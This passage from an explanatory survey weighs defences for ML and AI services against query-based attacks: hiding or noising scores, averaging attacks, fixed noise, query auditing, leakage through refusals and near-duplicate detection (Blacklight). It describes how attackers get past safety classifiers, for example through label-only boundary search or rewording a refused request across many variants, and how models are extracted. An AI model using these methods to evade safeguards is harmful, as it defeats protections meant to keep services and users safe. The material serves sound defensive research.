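*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) attributes such restrictions to the risk of extraction. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, and security may not be the only one. After a model has reasoned to a conclusion, it may write it with near certainty even if the reasoning was shaky, so the probabilities are less useful than they were for older models.

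Providers also limit access to a model's reasoning. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI has shown only summaries for its o-series models, and Anthropic for Claude 4. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese guide to Gemini's reasoning, describes an encrypted record with an optional summary. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's reasoning blocks are empty by default, and the service may decline requests that push the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. A summary coarsens the reasoning much as rounding 0.9137 to 0.91 coarsens a score, but there is no simple way to calculate how much information the summary removes.

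Some interfaces also let developers write the first words of the model's reply. DeepSeek allows this, while Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues include such options, token probabilities and reasoning in a service's "interface profile". They argue that a defence may work with one profile and fail when the provider changes a single component. Logit bias, for example, made hidden probabilities recoverable.

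When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's reply includes the policy area, which reveals a little more than a bare label would. If there were three areas, such as biology, cybersecurity and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, there would be four possible outcomes, including no refusal, and a reply could contain up to two bits instead of one. The detail is useful to honest developers, whose software can retry the request on a model that Anthropic recommends for that area.

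Hiding even this detail would not make a safeguard secure. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a search can succeed using only flagged/not-flagged replies, though the search triggers many flags.

### What honest users lose

Honest customers use scores to decide how far to trust an answer. In Dong's example, a model classifies a lukewarm restaurant comment as positive, negative or neutral, with token probabilities of 97.9% for neutral, 0.8% for positive and 0.4% for negative. A developer might accept any label with a probability above 90%, and send a case to a person if the top two probabilities are close.

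Such a threshold can save a lot of work. Suppose a company uses a model to classify 1,000 complaints and the model gets 50 of them wrong. If 35 of those mistakes are among the 100 complaints with the lowest scores, someone can catch all 35 by checking just those 100. Without scores, the company might check a random 100, which would contain only about five mistakes.

Rounding to two decimals would hardly affect this. The restaurant probabilities would become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.00, and the model would still be well above the 90% threshold. Rounding harms ranking sooner, especially when the probabilities are small. If a bank's model gives two transactions fraud probabilities of 0.1% and 0.4%, both become 0.00, and the bank can't tell that one is four times as likely to be fraudulent.

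Scores also let customers check a model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. A customer who compares past scores with outcomes can find out that the model is overconfident and raise the threshold. With labels alone, the customer can measure how often the model is wrong, but not whether its errors tend to have low confidence scores.

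One developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted token probabilities as a simple measure of confidence in classification labels, but they disappeared when the developer also required the model to answer in a fixed format. Developers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, provided the model's answers vary. If the model gives the same label 90% of the time, 100 requests will estimate that rate with a standard error of about three percentage points. But this costs 100 times as much as one request, and it makes an honest customer look more like an attacker to any system that monitors repeated queries.

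Hiding scores hinders outside evaluators more, because they often look for rare failures. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer to a question about a drug dose. If the service shows the probabilities of enough alternative answers, an evaluator can see that risk in a single reply. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need to ask the question about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one at least once.

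## Does noise slow an attacker more than it hurts honest users?

Random noise can hide the small differences between scores that guide an attacker, but an attacker who repeats each query can average the noise away. The number of repeats needed depends on how large the noise is compared with the difference the attacker is trying to detect.

### The price of averaging

Suppose a spam filter adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. An attacker has two versions of a message whose true scores differ by 0.01, and wants to know which is lower. If the attacker submits each version once, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the version with the lower noisy score also has the lower true score only 56% of the time.

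If the attacker submits each version n times and compares the averages, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 × √(2/n). To be right 95% of the time, the attacker needs the true difference to be 1.645 times this size, so

n = 2 × (1.645 × 0.05/0.01)² ≈ 135.3

The attacker therefore needs 136 repeats of each version, or 272 queries for one comparison.

The table shows how this number changes with the noise and what happens to honest users if the filter blocks every message whose noisy score is above 0.5.

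| Noise (standard deviation) | Repeats of each version | Spam with a true score of 0.60 that gets through | Spam with a true score of 0.90 that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 34 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 136 | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 542 | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 2,165 | 31% | 2.3% |

Doubling the noise quadruples the attacker's work but only doubles the typical error in a score. This is the main argument for adding noise. It is a good argument for customers who read the scores themselves, but weaker for those who need the label, because raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 gives about seven times as many borderline messages the wrong label.

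The filter could avoid those errors by choosing the label before it adds noise to the score. But the labels would then be exact, and an attacker could ignore the scores and use a label-only attack.

In practice, the attacker may need fewer repeats than the table suggests. The number of repeats depends on the ratio of the noise to the difference in scores, and the attacker has some control over that difference. A larger change to the message might move the score by 0.05 instead of 0.01, and six repeats would then be enough. A search can also make progress with comparisons that are right less than 95% of the time, although it wastes more steps.

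*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) analyses algorithms that search for the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped function using only noisy measurements of its value. After T queries with noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible guarantee on the remaining error is proportional to σ/√T. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of queries needed for a given error, even with the best algorithm. The paper also describes an algorithm that achieves this rate, so noise of any fixed size slows the search but doesn't make it impossible.

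Theory is much less useful for predicting how many queries a real attack takes. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that even with exact values, an algorithm that makes no random choices may need a number of queries almost proportional to the square of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, that square is about 9.4 million. But in *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), an attack called Square needed an average of only 115 queries per image against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The proof concerns the hardest functions and an algorithm that must get close to the lowest point, whereas an attacker can stop at any image that the classifier gets wrong, and there are usually many of those close to the original image.

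### Random Noise Defense

Qin and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this defence, Random Noise Defense, in 2021. It adds noise to the input instead of the score. The service changes every pixel by a small random amount, then classifies the altered image.

They write ν for the size of the defender's noise and μ for the size of the attacker's step. According to their analysis, the protection depends on the ratio ν/μ. Their bound on the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about six times as high when the noise and the step are the same size, and about 230 times as high when the noise is ten times as large as the step.

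An attacker can respond to the noise by taking larger steps, but these give a cruder estimate of the slope. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, increasing the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised an attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out a flaw in using the bound as a security guarantee. The bound is an upper limit on the number of queries the attacker will need, but a defender needs a lower limit, a number of queries below which the attacker can't succeed.

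Qin and colleagues tested seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with up to 10,000 queries per image. They also tuned the attacks to counter the noise by adjusting the step size and averaging up to ten replies.

| Attack | Failure rate without noise | Failure rate with noise (ν = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 1% | 5% |
| Square | 2% | 11.6% |
| ZO-signSGD | 6% | 14.3% |
| SignHunter | 3% | 22.6% |
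| Bandit | 3% | 47.8% |
| SimBA | 4% | 54.9% |
| ECO | 0% | 68.8% |

The noise reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6%, so honest users got wrong answers nearly twice as often (6.4% of the time instead of 3.4%).

Attackers can choose their method, so the attack that fails least often matters most to a defender. NES, which estimates the slope of the margin from many random steps, still succeeded on 95% of the images. The noise raised the average number of queries in its successful attacks from 466 to 843, or about 1.8 times as many, while making honest users' errors about 1.9 times as common. Square's average rose more, from 137 queries to 762, but that is still a small number.

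More noise does not obviously improve the trade-off between slowing attackers and hurting honest users. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tests the same kind of defence at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and noise of 0.02 lowered it by 3.8. On ImageNet, the losses were 0.7 and 2.2 points. Doubling the noise more than tripled the loss on both datasets. The paper also cites earlier evidence that accuracy falls in proportion to the noise's variance, the square of its standard deviation. If so, input noise makes honest users' labels less accurate at about the same rate as it increases the number of queries an attacker must average, and the advantage of the square law disappears.

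Qin and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier on noisy images to make it tolerate noise, which let them raise ν to 0.05 with an accuracy of 92.4%. The lowest failure rate among the seven attacks rose from 5% to 37.8%. A company that can retrain its model can therefore get much more protection from noise than one that only adds it to the inputs.

### Does averaging work in practice?

Both groups argued that averaging would be of limited help to an attacker. Noise in the input passes through a nonlinear model, so the average reply may not equal the reply without noise. Byun and colleagues give the example of a function that adds up the squares of its inputs. Its value is zero when every input is zero, but if noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, the average value is about 15, however many replies the attacker collects.

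This bias may not protect the service much. The defended service classifies noisy images, so an attacker has to find an image that it gets wrong with the noise included. Because the average reply describes how the service behaves with noise, it may guide the attacker better than the exact score the attacker failed to recover.

Averaging also uses up queries. In a separate test by Qin and colleagues with a fixed allowance of 10,000 queries, averaging ten replies cut Square's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. But on ImageNet it raised NES's failure rate slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, presumably because the attack could take fewer steps.

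Dashtbani and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, using Square against a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise of 0.01. Without averaging, the attack fooled the classifier on 56.8% of the images in 1,000 steps. Averaging five replies per step raised this to 77.4%, and averaging ten raised it to 82.7%. On a different sample of images, the attack succeeded on 97.0% with 25 replies per step but only 83.7% with 100, probably another effect of running out of queries. The successful attacks with 25 replies per step took an average of 1,264 queries, far fewer than they would have needed at the 136 repeats per step in the example above.

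An attacker can also skip the averaging and keep searching. In another of their tests, the unaveraged attack succeeded on 76.1% of images within 1,000 queries and 86.4% within 10,000. The 1,000-query figure is well above the 56.8% in the averaging test, so the results vary considerably with the set-up. Still, both tests fit the prediction that protection weakens as the attacker makes more queries.

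Noise looked better in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, who used 1,000 ImageNet images that their classifiers had labelled correctly. With up to 2,500 queries, the Square attack reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy on these images to 1.6%. Noise of 0.01 raised this to 46.4%, and noise of 0.02 to 53.3%. They tried several changes to the attacker's tactics in response to the noise, but not averaging, so the test probably overstates how well noise works against an attacker who knows it is there.

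### Trying again

Fresh noise can also help attackers who don't search at all. If a service is right about a given input 99% of the time, someone who submits that input 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

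If each reply is right with probability p and the replies are independent, the chance that N replies are all right is p^N. If the defence instead always uses the same noise, its replies to a given input are either all right or all wrong. It might make just as many mistakes on average, but repeating the query doesn't help.

Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed noise in randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Their deterministic version used the same set of noise patterns for every image. On CIFAR-10, the random version was less robust against an attacker who resubmitted the same image, even when each vote used 100 copies.

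They then tested whether such defences work because they are random, this time against attackers with full access to the model. Randomized smoothing and another defence were about as robust in fixed form as in random form. A third defence, which removes noise with an image-generating model, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the processing that follows the noise.

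Despite these results, noise may still help against a search that relies on comparing scores, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge evidence that randomness makes such attacks harder. But a company that uses fresh noise to slow the search also gives every attacker repeated chances to benefit from a random mistake by the service. This matters most for a service such as a malware filter, where one mistake is enough for an attack to succeed.

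### Scores that point the wrong way

Several newer defences change only the confidence scores, not the labels. Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies the model's internal scores by a random positive number before converting them into probabilities. The ranking of the labels stays the same, but the confidence can change a lot. If a classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, multiplying its internal scores by 0.5 gives 0.60 and 0.40, while multiplying them by 10 gives 0.9998 and 0.0002.

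With multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, this defence cut Square's success rate on one CIFAR-10 classifier from 100% to 43%. Averaging 100 replies raised it back to 73% in a separate test. The defence also made the scores less trustworthy, as multipliers between 0.5 and 10 increased the gap between the classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points on average.

Averaging repeated answers does not remove a distortion that is always the same. One such defence, AAA, reshapes the scores so that an attacker who uses them to choose each step often moves in the wrong direction. It worked well until attackers adapted to its pattern. Dashtbani and colleagues found that an attack designed for AAA succeeded on 81.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary attack, though the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946. Fu and colleagues independently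 found a similar weakness.

Fu and colleagues' defence divides the range of scores into narrow bands and distorts neighbouring bands differently, so an attacker's real improvement may appear as a rise or a fall. With this defence, three ImageNet classifiers kept between 60.9% and 81.4% of their labels correct against the most successful of four attack tactics, compared with 36.8% to 56.3% with AAA.

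Their theory predicts much stronger protection. If small changes to an image can't move the score much, an ordinary attack should have an exponentially small chance of success against a randomized version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. But in their experiment, the ordinary attack beat that version on about 30% of the images for one classifier, with only 2,500 queries. The theory's assumptions must have failed for many of those images.

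The most recent of these defences calculates, for each image, the distortion of the scores that would most mislead an attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7% within 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time against this defence, compared with 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against AAA.

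Slowing attackers this way also distorts the scores honest users receive. On ImageNet, the total change across all the probabilities averaged 0.58, which is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others, as if the service reported 0.90 and 0.10 as 0.61 and 0.39. Input noise of 0.01 caused a total change of only 0.11.

None of these defences can protect a service better than label-only access does, because an attacker can always ignore the scores. A company whose customers need only labels could hide the scores, which would be easier and not mislead anyone. The distortions are useful mainly when customers need scores but can tolerate large errors in them.

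### Noise near the boundary

Noise might hurt fewer honest users if the service added it only where attackers learn the most. Zheng and colleagues' boundary differentially private layer, described earlier, works this way. If 2% of honest queries fall in the zone where it adds noise and it flips 46% of their labels, fewer than 1% of all labels change, but all the harm falls on customers with borderline cases.

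*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested the layer against query flooding, in which the attacker repeats the same queries many times and averages the replies. The extraction rate, a measure of how closely the attacker's copy matched the original model, was between 61% and 67% across three datasets with 1,000 queries, between 75% and 85% with 5,000, and 88% on all three with 20,000.

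The layer's stored replies should have made the extra copies useless. Li and colleagues don't explain how their attack got around the stored replies, so they may have tested a version of the layer that drew fresh noise each time.

### How fixed noise works

Storing every reply is one way to make noise repeatable. Diffix, the commercial query system that Cohen and Nissim attacked, computed fixed noise instead. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, describe the steps for a query that counts the men aged 37 in one postcode:

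1. The system splits the query into its three conditions: sex, age and postcode.
2. For each condition, it combines the text with a secret value and uses the result to start a random number generator. This produces a noise value with a standard deviation of 1, which is the same whenever that condition appears.
3. For each condition, it produces another noise value in the same way, but this time it also includes the identities of everyone the query covers.
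4. It adds all six noise values to the true count.

The total noise has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. The system can reproduce the same noise at any time without storing anything. The identities in step 3 are meant to stop analysts from isolating one person by comparing queries.

TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for census data, always applies the same noise to the same group of people, as the ONS method for the 2021 census does. The noise stays within a fixed range, and the tool hides very small counts.

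### Related questions bring averaging back

An analyst can get around TableBuilder's rule by calculating the same number in many ways. For example, the number of people in a suburb equals the number under 30 plus the number aged 30 or over. It also equals the number under 50 plus the number aged 50 or over. Each of these four groups contains a different set of people, so each count has its own noise, but both sums have the same true total. With 12 age groups, there are 2,047 ways to divide the suburb's residents in two.

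Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, tested this weakness on artificial data, using a program that mimicked TableBuilder. The noise was a whole number between −2 and 2, so the sum of two counts had noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 200 such sums reduced this to about 0.14. Because the true total is a whole number, rounding the average gives the exact answer whenever the error is below 0.5, which happens more than 99.9% of the time.

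They used 400 queries per count to recover all 107 counts in one column of the data, including six small counts that the program was supposed to hide. With only 100 queries per count, they still got 104 right.

Asghar and Kaafar concluded that the noise should depend on how many queries the system will answer. To leave an analyst as uncertain after 200 sums as after one, the noise would have to be about 14 times as large, with a standard deviation of 20 for each count instead of 1.4. An honest researcher could still use a count of 10,000, but a count of 30 would be nearly useless. The √n limit led to the same loss of useful data on small groups, and fixing the noise doesn't prevent it.

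More surprisingly, Diffix's noise itself revealed information. Two queries that cover the same people share some noise, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. If one query covers an extra person, less noise cancels, so the amount left over is a clue to whether that person belongs to the group. Gadotti and colleagues could also get fresh noise by rewriting a query in a logically equivalent form, because the system computed part of the noise from the query's text.

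In tests on four real datasets, the main attack inferred a person's private attribute correctly between 93.3% and 97.1% of the time, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries per person targeted 55.4% of the people and was right 91.7% of the time.

### The same problem in an AI service

An AI service could compute noise from a secret key and the exact input. This would stop an attacker from resubmitting the same image until the classifier made a mistake. But changing one pixel would produce new noise, and a search changes the image at almost every step anyway. If 136 tiny variations of an image have almost the same true score, averaging their replies reduces the noise about as well as averaging 136 replies to one image with new noise each time.

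The service could instead give similar images the same noise. Averaging over small variations would then not remove the noise, but an attacker could cancel it by subtracting one score from another. Suppose two similar images have true scores of 0.70 and 0.69, and the service adds 0.04 to both. It returns 0.74 and 0.73, which still differ by the true 0.01. A statistical agency faces less of this conflict because it can identify which people are in each group. An image has no such list of contributors, so the service has to decide how similar two images must be to share noise. The attacker can average the noise away if that standard is too strict, or subtract it if the standard is too loose.

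Language models have the same problem with paraphrases. If a message has five sentences and each can be worded in four ways, there are 1,024 versions with much the same meaning. A filter that computes its noise from the exact text gives each version its own noise, much as Diffix did with logically equivalent queries. An attacker could then learn how the filter scores the message by averaging over the versions, although some wordings would also change the true score.

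To compute the noise from a text's meaning, the service would have to judge when two texts mean the same thing. A small change in wording can matter a great deal, such as one that turns a question about a safe dose into one about a dangerous dose. If both questions got the same noise, an attacker could compare their scores exactly.

Fixed noise also gives limited protection against attackers who need only one mistake. Suppose a safeguard wrongly allows 1% of the wordings of a request that it should refuse. Repeating one wording no longer helps the attacker, but if the errors are independent, trying 100 wordings gives about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. An honest user whose harmless question is wrongly refused also has to reword it to get another chance, and may not think to do so.

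## Can a service audit queries and refuse or flag the dangerous ones?

Noise fails against related queries partly because the service adds it to each answer separately. Query auditing considers queries together by comparing each new one with earlier ones.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, distinguishes two forms of auditing. An offline auditor checks whether the answers a database has already given together reveal anything forbidden, so it can detect a breach but not prevent one. An online auditor receives queries one at a time and decides whether to answer each.

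A user learns something from refusals as well as from answers. An online auditor therefore can't protect the data by running the offline check on each new query, as if the database had already answered it, and refusing whenever the check finds a breach.

### When a refusal gives away the secret

Suppose a database holds the salaries of five people, x₁ to x₅, in units of $10,000. Users may ask for the highest salary in any group, but nobody may learn a particular person's salary. A user asks for the maximum of all five and gets 10. This answer is safe because any of the five could be the one who earns that salary. The user then asks for the maximum of the first four.

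If the true answer is 10, at least one of the first four earns 10, and the user can't tell which. If the true answer is lower, such as 8, the fifth person must earn 10. The auditor therefore answers in the first case and refuses in the second. A user who knows how the auditor works can conclude from a refusal that x₅ = 10, which the refusal was meant to hide.

A user who doesn't know who earns the most can ask five such questions, leaving out a different person each time. Unless two people tie for the top salary, the auditor answers four of the questions and refuses one, and the refusal identifies the top earner.

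The offline check is quick and correct. Nobody can earn more than the smallest of the maximums reported for groups that include them. If only one member of a group could earn as much as the group's maximum, that member must earn it. For example, if the maximum of x₁ and x₂ is 9 and the maximum of x₁ and x₃ is 4, then x₁ is at most 4, so x₂ is 9. Information leaks only when the auditor uses this check to decide which queries to refuse.

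In another of Shmatikov's examples, which comes from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were above 5, many combinations would fit, and the auditor would have answered. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

The other concerns scores between 0 and 100. The auditor refuses any answer that would narrow someone's score to a range of one point. A user asks for the total of the first two scores and is refused, which happens only if the total is at most 1 or at least 199. The user then asks for the total of the second and third. The auditor takes account of earlier answers but not earlier refusals, so it allows the query and returns 50. The second score can't be above 50, so the total of the first two must be at most 1. The first two scores must therefore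 each be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

If all scores are equally likely, the first total is extreme enough for a refusal only one time in 10,000, so learning whether the auditor refuses reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average. Average leakage would therefore make this auditor look almost perfectly safe, even though a refusal rules out all but one in 10,000 of the possible pairs of scores.

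### Refusals that users could have predicted

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, in which refusals depend only on what the user already knows. Shmatikov explains the definition with an imaginary simulator that is given the new query and all earlier queries and answers, but not the data. If the simulator can always make the same decision as the auditor, the user could have predicted every refusal and so learns nothing from it.

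For maximum queries, the auditor can keep its refusals from revealing anything by considering every answer that is consistent with the earlier ones, not only the true answer, and refusing if any of them would expose someone. Suppose a user knows that the highest of five salaries is 10 and asks for the highest of the first four. An answer below 10 would reveal that the fifth person earns 10, so the auditor refuses the question no matter who earns 10.

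The drawback is extra refusals. If each of the five is equally likely to be the top earner, the true answer to the refused question would have been harmless four times out of five. The auditor also refuses the other four questions that leave out one person. It would still answer a second question about any two or three of the five, because no possible answer would determine anyone's salary.

Some older auditors already fit the definition. Chin and Ozsoyoglu's audit expert, the matrix method for totals described earlier, decides whether to answer based on who is included in each total, without using the salaries. Any user could do the same calculation, so its refusals reveal nothing about the salaries.

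Yes/no attributes are much harder. Any count of people with diabetes could equal the size of the group, which would expose everyone in it. An auditor that refuses whenever some possible answer would expose someone must refuse every count, even for a city of a million people. Shmatikov suggests in his slides that the auditor should therefore consider the actual values in the database, but then its refusals can leak information again.

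Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim avoided this problem by counting a breach only when the answers make it much more or less likely that someone's value lies in some small range. The auditor can then disregard extremely unlikely outcomes, such as a city where everyone has diabetes. They showed that with this definition an auditor can handle totals and remain simulatable, but it has to assume something about how the data are distributed.

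Later researchers argued that simulatable auditing withholds more useful answers than privacy requires, because a refusal can reveal a little about the data without exposing anyone. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) proposes working out everything that each refusal reveals and using that in every later decision. In the example with the scores, such an auditor would keep track of what its first refusal revealed and work out that answering the second question would expose the third person. In the salary example, the first refusal gives away the whole secret, so the auditor also has to work out what a refusal would reveal before it refuses. This takes more computation because the auditor has to solve a series of optimization problems.

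### When exact auditing takes too long

An auditor may also be unable to work out what a set of answers reveals. Linear algebra is enough for totals of numbers that could have any value. But if each value must be 0 or 1, the same totals can reveal more. Shmatikov gives an example with four people, whose values are 1 if they have some condition and 0 if they don't:

w + x + y = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

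If the values could be any numbers, these equations would have infinitely many solutions, and nobody's value would be certain. The last two equations show that x and y are equal. Since each value is 0 or 1, x and y must both be 0, because if both were 1 the first total would be at least 2. Then w and z are 1, so the three counts reveal all four people's values.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2003 that detecting such exposures is coNP-complete. Two databases that fit all the answers but differ on one person prove that this person is not exposed, and such a proof is easy to check. But no efficient method can decide every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) shows that the problem remains this hard even if every count covers just three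 people and every answer is 1.

Their short argument relies on sets of answers that may contradict one another, but a real database's answers never do. The problem is still hard when the answers are consistent. Someone could construct a database in which one person's value acts as a switch. All the answers fit if the switch is 1, and whether they also fit if it is 0 depends on the solution to an arbitrarily difficult logic puzzle. The auditor knows the true database, but it still has to work out whether a different database would have given the same answers.

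Jonsson and Krokhin also sorted every kind of query about attributes with finitely many values into those that an auditor can check efficiently and those for which auditing is coNP-complete. The second half of this result depended on a conjecture about constraint satisfaction problems, which *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs* (2017) proved. Jonsson and Krokhin found that a stricter privacy standard can be much harder to enforce. For some queries about an attribute with three possible values, an auditor can efficiently check whether a user knows someone's exact value, but not whether the user has narrowed it down to two.

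These results cover exact auditing in the worst case. They don't rule out a method that works quickly on most real queries, or a cautious one that refuses some safe queries. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan give a cautious rule for counts, under which nobody is exposed if each person with the condition appears in the same queries as someone without it, and vice versa. Swapping the two people's values would leave every answer unchanged, so no user could tell which of them has the condition. An auditor can check this quickly, but it has to refuse any query that would leave someone without a match, even if the answer would have been harmless.

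### Refusals from an AI safeguard

Like a database's refusal, an AI service's refusal reveals information if the service bases it on something hidden. A database can make its rule for refusing public while keeping its data secret, but with a learned safeguard the rule itself is secret, including the classifier's weights and cutoff. When a spam filter blocks a message, the sender learns which side of the cutoff that message is on. The search reported by the UK's AI Security Institute could use this kind of information to succeed with only flagged/not-flagged replies.

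Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim defined simulatable auditing for databases, so applying it to a learned safeguard is an inference. A simulatable safeguard would make only refusals that users could predict from what they already know. A company could achieve this by publishing the classifier. Its refusals would then reveal nothing new, because users could run the classifier themselves. But an attacker could also use a private copy to search for a successful input, with no limit on queries.

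The company could instead publish a simple rule that doesn't use the classifier, such as refusing every question about a certain class of drugs. Suppose the service gets 1,000 questions a day about those drugs, and the hidden classifier would have refused ten. The public rule would also refuse the other 990, as in the salary example but on a larger scale. A narrower public rule would refuse fewer honest users, but an attacker could see exactly what it doesn't cover.

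A safeguard that relies on a hidden boundary therefore can't be fully simulatable. If the boundary affects which requests the service refuses, the user can't predict the outcome of some requests, and each of those outcomes reveals something about the boundary. Replacing refusals with useless answers would hide this information only from attackers who can't tell whether an answer is useful.

The service can weaken the signal through offline auditing, in which the classifier only flags requests, without telling the user, and people review the flags later. The attacker gets no immediate verdict, and the reviewers have time to examine many requests together. But the service has already answered every flagged request by the time anyone reviews it. The delay may be acceptable if the attacker needs thousands of replies, as in copying a model, but not if one answer is enough to cause harm.

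A service can also refuse a query because of how it relates to the user's earlier queries. The user already knows those queries, so such a refusal doesn't reveal where the safeguard's boundary lies.

### Looking for near-duplicates

Stateful detection recognises an attack by comparing a query with stored earlier ones. A query-based attack on an image classifier submits many slightly different versions of one picture, while honest users seldom submit two pictures that are almost the same. The service only has to recognise this pattern, whereas an auditor of totals has to work out what the combined replies reveal.

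Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed a fast system of this kind for images. It works as follows:

1. It rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50. This removes most tiny changes.
2. It lays the image out as one long row of numbers and takes every run of 20 consecutive numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,053 such runs, which overlap.
3. It combines each run with a secret value and computes a hash, a number that no one can predict without the secret or convert back into the original run.
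4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint. This is effectively a random sample, but the same image always produces the same one.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of all the stored queries, and flags the new query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match any one of them.

If an attacker's change affects 300 of the 3,053 runs, more than 40 of the 50 hashes will usually still match. Blacklight can compare a query with 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes. It periodically deletes the fingerprints and chooses a new secret value, for example once a day.

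Blacklight's refusals are close to simulatable, because attackers know how similar their own queries are. They can't predict every borderline refusal without the secret value, but learning about that value doesn't help them locate the classifier's boundary. Refusals can also leak information about other customers' stored queries. Someone who submits a picture for the first time and gets a refusal may conclude that another customer has already submitted nearly the same picture.

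Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Median queries to succeed without Blacklight | Average queries before the first flag | Share of the attack's queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4% |
| NES, labels only | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4% |
| Boundary | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8% |
| ECO | 760 | 2 | 99.6% |
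| HopSkipJump | 957 | 6 | 96.4% |

On all four classifiers, Blacklight flagged every attack before it succeeded. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. That is weaker evidence that Blacklight works on the handwritten-digit classifier, where four of the five attacks usually failed within 100,000 queries even without it.

The last column matters most against a persistent attacker, who can switch accounts after the first flag and continue. An earlier system, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, also detected attacks early, but it cleared its memory after each detection and flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries. Persistent attackers succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't make the next query look new.

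At the standard threshold of 25 matching hashes, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Lowering the threshold to 15 raised this to 0.74% on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues allowed attackers to make changes to the image four times the usual size, Blacklight detected 40% of Boundary attacks and 40% of HopSkipJump attacks at the standard threshold. The lower threshold raised detection of Boundary attacks to 95% but left detection of HopSkipJump attacks at 40%.

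Blacklight also depends on attackers needing many queries. To imitate more efficient attacks, Li and colleagues kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected all the ECO attacks, but only 31% of the label-only NES attacks.

An attacker could also stop after each rejection and wait for Blacklight to delete its fingerprints. The fastest attack would have had to wait for an average of 1,092 deletions, which would take about three years if Blacklight deleted fingerprints daily and about 46 days if it deleted them hourly. Deleting fingerprints more often to save storage therefore makes waiting more practical for an attacker.

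Attackers later adapted to stateful defences and defeated several of them, so the figures for Blacklight are best read as results against the attacks of 2020.

### Detection against false positives

Any system that flags similar queries has to set a threshold for similarity. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to prove how much detection is possible at a given false-positive rate.

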